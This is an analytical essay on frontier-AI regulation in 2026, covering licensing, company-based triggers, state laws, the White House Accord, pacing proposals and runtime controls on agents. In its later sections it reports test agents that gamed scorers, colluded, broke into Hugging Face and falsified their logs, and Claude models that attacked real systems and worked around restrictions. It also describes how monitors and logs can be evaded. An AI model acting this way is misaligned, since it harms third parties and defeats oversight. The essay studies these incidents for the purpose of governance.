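In other respects, the events of June fell short of licensing. An applicant for a licence normally knows the conditions, gets a decision and can appeal it. There were no published conditions for either company to meet, and OpenAI complied with a request, not an order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the fact. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

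The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress. In mid-October, Conner still could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

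In June 2026, American developers seem to have needed the government's consent to release their strongest models, though this was probably not yet a licensing system. The government's two interventions in one month strongly suggest that it had power over releases, but they are too few to establish a settled practice. Secrecy since August has made it hard to tell what the practice is now.

The administration took two models off the market ten days after the order, while the EU needed years to write its rules and another year before it could enforce them. The intervention worked because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it controls. The same order would have had no effect on copies of an open Chinese model, so customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June could have switched to a model that no government had reviewed or could withdraw. RANE warns that such restrictions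 could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

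## Rules that attach to AI companies

The US government's interventions in June 2026 concerned models that were on sale or about to be. But a company may keep a model for its own use and never sell it. It can also lose a trade secret or overlook a saboteur without any change to its models. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI law should start from the company. They reached this conclusion largely by rejecting both models and uses as the main trigger for regulation.

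### Why not models or uses?

Compute is a poor proxy for danger, but basing rules directly on a model's dangerous tendencies could be worse. If the rules applied to any model with a strong tendency to deceive people, a developer could avoid them by never testing for deception. Most public knowledge of such tendencies comes from developers, so the rules would discourage research that regulators need. They would also take effect late, because the tendencies are likely to form during training, when they are hardest to measure.

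Rules triggered by how a model is used put the duty on the organization using it, which can do little about the model itself. A bank that buys a model can't see whether training has made it prone to deceive users, and couldn't retrain it if so. Legislators would also have to foresee how people will use a technology that has so many uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That is an extreme reading of an unusually broad bill, so it is a stronger objection to HB 1709 than to use-based rules in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some such rules may be needed,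 and their proposal excludes narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims.

They use finance and insurance as a positive model. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, often with different rules for different sizes, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve medicines individually, since changes inside a manufacturer don't make pills that have already left the factory more dangerous.

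A model that runs on the developer's own servers resembles the bank's product, since the developer can change it at any time and has to keep defending it against new attacks. An open-weight model is more like the pill, because nothing the developer does later affects the copies people have downloaded. The bank analogy therefore fits Anthropic and OpenAI well but Moonshot rather poorly.

### A billion dollars a year

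Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on models trained on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. A company that spent $2 billion only on weather forecasting models would not be covered. Legislators could choose another sum or count only spending on compute.

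The $1 billion spending trigger is high compared with the usual compute thresholds. At the chip speed and the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, $1 billion buys about 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly nine training runs at the American threshold of 10^26. A company could train one such model for $114 million and stay below the trigger if its staff, experiments and other models cost less than $886 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately chose a high trigger to spare start-ups and let a small number of officials focus on a small number of firms.

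Spending is also easier to follow than training compute, because companies already record it in their accounts and a legislator with no technical training can understand it. But with a yearly figure, a company that spent heavily in 2026 and then cut back would no longer be covered in 2028, even if it still held the models it had trained. The sample text doesn't address this. A statute could keep covering a company for as long as it held a dangerous model, but the statute would then have to define which models are dangerous.

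### Who is covered, and what they must do

The trigger determines only who is covered, so a law could use a spending trigger and then require a test of every model, or use a model trigger and then impose duties on the whole company. Under the second design, a company that had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP might have to screen new staff and guard its research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this combination as a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps the problems of measuring compute.

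They take no position on how strict the duties should be, partly because they may disagree with each other. The duties could range from disclosure alone to something like nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before its riskiest decisions.

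Even a simple disclosure rule works differently when it applies to the company rather than to each model. If a developer must file a report for every new model, the law has to define "new", and developers constantly retrain, combine and extend existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency they have found in anything they are training, storing or running. Between reports, developers would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Lawyers could still argue about what counts as "major" or "large", but they would be arguing about capability and danger, which is what regulators care about, rather than about where one model ends and the next begins.

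### Models that stay inside

Besides theft and sabotage, rules on single models can miss dangers that come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that has been given no dangerous biological data, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could still help someone make a weapon.

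*Internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model within the company, is probably the largest gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff want the companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want them to stop training new ones.

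The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom presumably hope to change their employers' policy. But parts of it are easy to check. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an unreleased version of Claude, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Neither company denied to Mills having such models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

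Anthropic is right about that, and it is a problem for any rule that takes effect only at release. A model that is never released doesn't enter the testing programme set up by the June order, and the EU's guidelines cover only some internal use. Strict release rules could make matters worse by giving a company another reason to keep its strongest model internal, where it can write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Rules on the company would apply whether or not it released the model.

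### California and New York mix the triggers

Two American states have passed laws similar to Ball and Ramakrishnan's intermediate step. California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI developers, has been in force since January 2026. Under SB 53, a company becomes a *frontier developer* when it trains or starts training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. It becomes a *large frontier developer*, with further duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

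The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
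|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Model trigger | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | The same |
| Company trigger for the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
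| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

California's law explicitly covers internal deployment. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer also sends the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't find out what Anthropic and OpenAI have told California about the models that alarmed their employees.

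Under the revenue condition, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product would not count as a large developer, however powerful its models were. It would have to report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections, but it would not have to send the state summaries of internal risk, even though it uses its models only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it.

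Most of the incidents that California requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The penalties are also small. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's is 3%. Neither state requires outside tests or can block a model because it is dangerous. The laws are meant to inform officials, so their value depends on what officials can do with the information.

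### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These duties attach to a company rather than a model, and only if the company signs. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

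The Accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Due by | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
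| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The controls at least address the right problem. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such unexpected access describes the Hugging Face break-in fairly well.

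The Accord is a weak audit system, though. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist, and each company sets its own standards. An accountant checks a company's books against rules that someone else wrote, but an AI auditor in January may have only the client's draft to go by. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is a little less fair now than it was in September, because the December dates let anyone see whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

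### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much of this to become law. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says two developments changed his mind about the pace of AI: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

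A second essay followed in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines federal legislation with five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
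- A speed limit would prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement.
- Government and industry would together pace the frontier, and the government would have the power to block risky training.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, on the grounds that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Under the speed limit, the most unusual of the five rules, a developer that trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it in research on the next one. In the meantime, its engineers could study the new model and keep using older ones for research. Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day version. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), thinks even this helps because it breaks the tightest loop, where a new model "immediately starts improving the next".

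In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because research continues during each wait. So Häggström is right that 14 days adds little delay overall. It might still let people notice that a particular model is untrustworthy before it helps develop the next one, if two weeks is long enough to find out.

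The speed limit also brings back the difficulty that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid, because someone has to decide when a model is new, when its training has finished and whether it is much stronger than the previous one. A developer that improved one model a little every week might never have to wait.

Anthropic also voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had plenty to fix. Anthropic adopted 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, a difference The Straits Times attributes to pressure from investors and competitors. A law binding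 every developer is supposed to remove part of that pressure.

On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Reece reads the two posts as showing that Amodei is more worried about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more worried about how far it gets ahead of us.

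### Slowing at home, restricting chips abroad

A company that waits while its rivals don't will fall behind, and so will a country. If a new model would have doubled the pace of research, a developer that waits 90 days loses about 45 days of progress. The best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the leaders in early December, so two such waits would use up nearly the whole lead if Chinese developers didn't wait as well.

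This is why Amodei pairs domestic rules with chip controls. The plan's international step is to seek agreement with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the three chip bills before Congress (the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act). The argument is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

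This is plausible. By the rough conversion used earlier, doubling the gap in compute adds about six months to a lead, enough for two waits of 90 days. That estimate is probably too high, and the export controls have had serious gaps. The controls also need the domestic rules, since they can't make companies spend the extra time on safety. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it.

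### Newcomers, foreigners and subsidiaries

A spending trigger can miss a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. At the prices used above, the training compute for Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4, would have cost about $7 million. Its developer could have spent 100 times that on staff and experiments and still been under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules on a few companies won't be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for the developers behind the frontier. They recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need watching because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first. That argument is convincing for loss of control, which worries people most in the strongest systems, but much less so for biological weapons, because the tenth developer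 to offer a dangerous ability may be the one a terrorist uses.

Another reason foreign developers are hard to reach is that national laws have limited force abroad. An American statute can bind a Chinese company that has American offices or customers, and a state can refuse the company access to its market. Neither measure can do much about a company that works in Beijing and publishes its weights for anyone to download. A government could pressure the cloud companies that host such a model, but not people who run it themselves. Beyond that, only agreement between governments would help. The American and Chinese governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

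Restructuring is a lesser worry. A developer might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion, but courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking law takes into account who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat connected firms as one employer. California already counts the revenue of affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion would be obvious because only five to ten firms could plausibly be at the frontier.

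### Who writes the rules?

When there are only a few companies, they are easier to regulate, but they can also organise more easily. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, had used the term for Amodei's November plan.

The charge can mean that large firms want expensive rules to keep out small ones. A high spending threshold answers this well because start-ups below it have no duties. The June testing framework had no such protection. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the framework at the White House in August, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept it private.

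Large firms may also want rules too weak to affect them, and a spending trigger does not prevent that. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what they would require of others. Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

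Part of this objection is out of date, because Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary scheme and by November Amodei was proposing to make it law. The problem of pay and independence remains. METR already evaluates Anthropic from the inside, and Anthropic could still redact much of the evidence in METR's November findings. Bank supervision offers a possible remedy. Examiners at the main federal regulator of national banks are public employees, and fees from the banks fund the agency, so no single bank can dismiss its own examiner.

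The critics can also point to Anthropic's lobbying in Congress. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating there. According to The Next Web, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the provision on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

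Six weeks later, Amodei took a firmer position in his essay, arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points. Both would burden Anthropic, which is evidence against the simplest version of Karpf's argument. But the essay is not binding, and the text legislators had in October was the weaker one.

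## Rules for AI agents while they run

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law on frontier developers had been in force for six months. The law required OpenAI to plan for risks from its own use of its models, yet OpenAI took about a week to notice the break-in. An agent can do serious damage in an afternoon, while the plans, reports and audits that rules on companies rely on take people weeks or months to write and read.

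The case for focusing on agents has three premises. First, how dangerous an agent is depends on what it does, which nobody can fully predict from the model. Second, somebody controls the accounts, tools and machines through which the agent acts, and can therefore watch and interrupt it. Third, they can do so quickly enough to prevent harm. The evidence for the first premise is good. The second is little help when the agent's operator is the one misusing it. The third did not hold in July at one of the world's best-funded AI companies.

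### Harmless steps that add up

An agent's *path* is the sequence of steps it takes on a task, such as a call to the model, a database lookup and an email. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that rules for agents have to cover whole paths, because many violations don't show up in any single step. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer database and permission to email people outside the company. If it does one and then the other, it may have leaked the customers' data, even though neither step looks wrong alone. Two of the three work at Kyvvu, a company that may have an interest in the idea. They report no experiments, but the example hardly needs them to show the problem.

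Several agents can together break a rule that each of them follows individually. Banks, for example, separate the staff who advise on takeovers from the staff who trade shares. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help, it may end up with information from both sides, even though each agent's log would look normal on its own.

No one can test every path an agent might take before it runs. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible paths, and it may take different ones on the same task. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent makes an error at one step in 10,000, it has a nearly 10% chance of making at least one error in a task of 1,000 steps.

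An agent's abilities also depend on where it works. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine. At first it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version, with a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its performance in one office poorly predicted its performance in the other. The losses stayed small because the agent had access only to a vending machine.

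### Chatbots, scripts and teams

Gardhouse and colleagues share the usual definition of an agent, which depends on vague phrases such as "complex goals" and "limited human oversight". Kaptein and colleagues use a definition that is easier to apply. They define an agent as a system in which a language model decides, while the system is running, which actions to take, how many and in what order.

By that definition, a chatbot is an agent if its model decides whether to search, reads what it finds and searches again, even if it changes nothing in the world. Such a chatbot can still cause harm, since a web page can contain hidden instructions and a search query can carry private information out of a company. A chatbot that always runs one search and summarises the results isn't an agent, because a programmer fixed the steps.

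A scheduled script that deletes records every night with nobody watching can ruin a business, but it isn't an agent, even if one of its steps uses a model to write a summary. It becomes an agent if the model decides which records to delete and what to do afterwards.

A team of agents is harder to classify. Each member fits the definition, but the harm may come from the team as a whole, and legislators have to decide whether a team of a thousand counts as one agent or a thousand. A rule applied to each agent separately would miss the breach of the bank's information barrier.

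In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree, with three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human help, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail. The nightly script scores high on working without help but very low on persistence, since it stops at the first error. Boddy and Joseph propose measuring these qualities from a model's internal activity and letting regulators set limits for each industry. They haven't yet shown that this works, and limits on persistence would restrict a large part of what customers pay for.

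A legislator could avoid much of the problem by basing duties on what software is permitted to do. Any software that can move money, run code or send messages without a person's approval would need a log and a way to stop it. This rule would also cover the script, which seems right because losing records harms a company whether or not a model chose the steps. But it would cover much ordinary software too, so the list of permissions would have to be short.

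### Seven hundred agents and a check that did not exist

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the July break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact the report.

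OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had impossible tasks, because the flaw involved couldn't be exploited in the way the test required. While looking for a way to cheat, some of these agents found traces of others in a shared system for installing software, and one agent turned that system into a message board. More than 50 agents found the board within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

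Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, according to their written reasoning. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by a shortcut, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Early accounts described the break-in as an attempt to steal answers, but METR found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves.

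At first, an agent installed software, noticed a trace of another agent and left a message, which would have alarmed few people. One agent later became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how slowly people traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. The activity leading up to the attack started in May, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on the 20th and disclosed this publicly on the 21st. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

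### Claude on real websites

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure, in which some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The instructions described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, another attacked outside systems, and a third attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same partner had built the evaluations in all these cases.

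The wrong connection doesn't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic also edited one transcript so that it gave Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs of being outside a simulation. The model recognised that it was now more likely to do real harm, but it attacked anyway. Anthropic stresses that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, that the models kept to their exercises and sometimes tried to stop, and that none concealed its actions. These are real differences from what happened at OpenAI, although Anthropic is judging its own product.

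In October the company reported a broader set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so access to a live web form mattered more here than advanced ability.

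### A law written for finished products

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act fits agents badly because it regulates fixed artefacts. The Act classifies models mainly by training compute and other AI systems by their intended use, and a company can determine both before an agent runs. If a customer later connects the agent to its payment system, the risk rises, but the duties under the Act may well stay the same.

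Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to *high-risk* ones, which are safety components of regulated products or systems intended for use in one of eight areas, such as education or the courts. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which makes sense when an output is either right or wrong, as in image recognition. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so there is no single accurate answer.

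Responsibility is divided among the company that trains the model, the one that builds the agent and the customer that uses it. The model's developer knows the most about the model, while the customer is most familiar with the setting where the agent runs. The Act relies on documents passed from one company to the next to share this knowledge, but a document can't give a customer the technical means to monitor or override an agent. Companies that make the tools agents use mostly fall outside the Act's categories, so little besides contracts binds them.

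Their third complaint is that monitoring is intermittent. Companies report before a product goes on sale and update those reports from time to time, so a report can be accurate when a company files it but not cover what the agent does a month later. More frequent monitoring would need specialists, and the AI Office pays its senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. METR employs about 30 people who work almost entirely on risks from agents, nearly as many as the AI Office has in its whole safety unit.

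The Act arguably already covers agents. The European Commission's guidance treats an agent as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and the rules for models can both apply. The code of practice for the largest models tells developers to test them with access to tools and lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough. Under amendments adopted in June, a customer that uses an agent for a high-risk purpose becomes its legal provider, and the original provider must usually help with documents and technical access. National authorities can inspect premises without warning and order a company to withdraw a system.

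Gardhouse and colleagues accept much of this and see the problem as more about how well the rules fit agents than whether they cover them. The counter-view is strong on paper, and a separate agent law that repeated these duties would be a mistake. But the high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, an authority with the power to inspect has to know there is something to look at, which OpenAI didn't know in July even though it had every record it needed.

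### Tools for watching and stopping agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) compares agents to the early internet, which needed shared systems for security and identification before people could safely shop on it. The paper calls for similar systems outside the agents to trace their actions to someone, shape how they deal with others, and detect and undo harm. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is more practical. It asks companies to restrict an agent's tools and access in advance and to make named people accountable for it. The US standards agency NIST is working on agent security and identity, but such standards are binding only if a law or contract adopts them.

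Developers publish little about how well these measures work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents on the market and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them. Ansari checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and provides better evidence of which tools exist.

| Instrument | In use | Main weakness |
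|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Providers identify the customer's account; no standard identifier for the agent | A hostile agent won't present one |
| Activity log | At all four providers | Too much to read; an agent may alter records within its reach |
| Limits on permissions | At all four | Usually ignore what the agent did earlier |
| Isolated environment | OpenAI sells one; the others mostly advise customers on building one | One wrong setting can open it |
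| Means to stop an agent | Providers can slow, suspend or end access | Someone has to notice in time |
| Incident reporting | California and the EU | Companies can't report what they haven't noticed |
| Liability | Ordinary law; California's suit is pending | Comes after the harm |

An *identifier* would show a website which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. When Hugging Face announced the attack, even OpenAI didn't know whose agents had carried it out. But agents that are breaking into a system are unlikely to identify themselves, and some of the July agents used credentials they had found. Identifiers are more useful in ordinary cases, such as when a police department wants to know who sent a strange tip.

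Logs are widespread, partly because providers need them for billing and catching abuse. OpenAI keeps its customers' abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but the false police tip took two months to come to light. The volume of logs is a worse problem. A monitor that raised a false alarm on only one transcript in a million would still produce about 481 false alarms on the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, alongside a handful of real cases. METR had to delegate much of its own reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

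The July agents also tampered with their records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found small falsifications that made it look as if the agent had run a different command. A log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so they can detect later changes, but outsiders can't check those signatures.

Permissions are the most direct control, since an agent without access to email can't send one. Their weakness is that they usually take no account of what came before. Kaptein and colleagues would have separate software evaluate each step before the agent takes it:

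chance of a violation = f(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

If the estimated probability of a violation is too high, the software blocks the step or asks a person. It would normally allow an outside email, but not if the agent had already read confidential client data. Ordinary permissions are the special case in which the estimate ignores the agent's earlier steps. Instructions in the prompt, such as "never email customer data", make a violation less likely but don't enforce anything. The scheme depends on someone writing good rules and estimating the probabilities sensibly, and nobody has shown that this is easy.

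Asking a person to approve every important step is impractical when a company runs many agents. If 1,000 agents each make 20 requests a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each request, the company needs about 42 full-time reviewers. A minute isn't long enough to reconstruct several hundred steps, so most reviewers would probably approve requests without properly checking them.

Anthropic now uses software that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The software automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This responds to problems much sooner than a quarterly report would, though Anthropic doesn't say how often the software misses an attempt.

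A stop button also needs a rule for who may press it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that the people an agent affects should decide whether it keeps running, by pledging a special currency for or against it. The agent's chips would need a signed licence that expires unless support holds up. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its pledges, which favours large groups over wealthy individuals. Five supporters who pledge 4 units each would together count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who pledges 36 would count for 36. The proposal is purely theoretical and excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it might suit a city's planning agent but not an agent in a hacking test.

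METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would look for what in an agent's training or situation led to the behaviour. Their findings would help other developers more than a notice that something went wrong. The proposal currently depends on companies' goodwill, and METR admits that it considered the risk of scaring them away while drafting its July findings.

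### Who can get around the controls

Ansari examined 20 mechanisms that could act while a model runs, including identity checks, logs and permissions. Six monitor the system, seven verify that the records are true, and seven restrict what the system does. Fifteen can already draw on commercial technology, two are near-term, two need more research and one is speculative. A second person rated seven of the 20 and was stricter about two of them, which would reduce the fifteen to thirteen.

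A mechanism has a commercial basis if companies already run something a regulator could build on, often for their own reasons. For example, providers count tokens to bill customers and limit request rates to keep their servers working. Ansari also rated how well each mechanism would withstand attempts to defeat it by 12 kinds of opponent: developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, each at three levels of capability.

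Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against an unskilled user, six against a moderately capable one and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a highly capable deployer, such as a state that runs models for its own purposes, and 17 are inadequate, because nearly all of them rely on the cooperation of whoever runs the servers and a state can run its own. Only sealed hardware, signed records of tool use and rate limits keep some value. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not the results of attacks, but more testing seems unlikely to show that a filter works against an opponent who can switch it off.

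People who retrain a model cause a narrower problem. They can remove refusals that developers trained into the model, but they can't remove a separate filter, an outside sandbox or an account suspension unless they also control the platform, as they usually do with a downloaded open-weight model.

### When they can stand in for hardware controls

Some of these mechanisms do much the same job as controls on hardware. Counting a customer's tokens is like reading a cloud company's billing records, and suspending an account is like disabling a chip. Ansari finds nine such pairs and argues that a regulator could use either control in a pair if the activity takes place mostly at the stage the regulator watches and developers cannot freely trade training compute for inference compute.

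If the second condition fails, people can get around either kind of control. A developer facing a limit on training can train a smaller model and let it work longer on each answer. Someone facing limits on use can build the ability into the model with further training. Reasoning models already gain much of their ability from inference, so the condition probably doesn't hold for frontier models, and a regulator would need both kinds of control for them.

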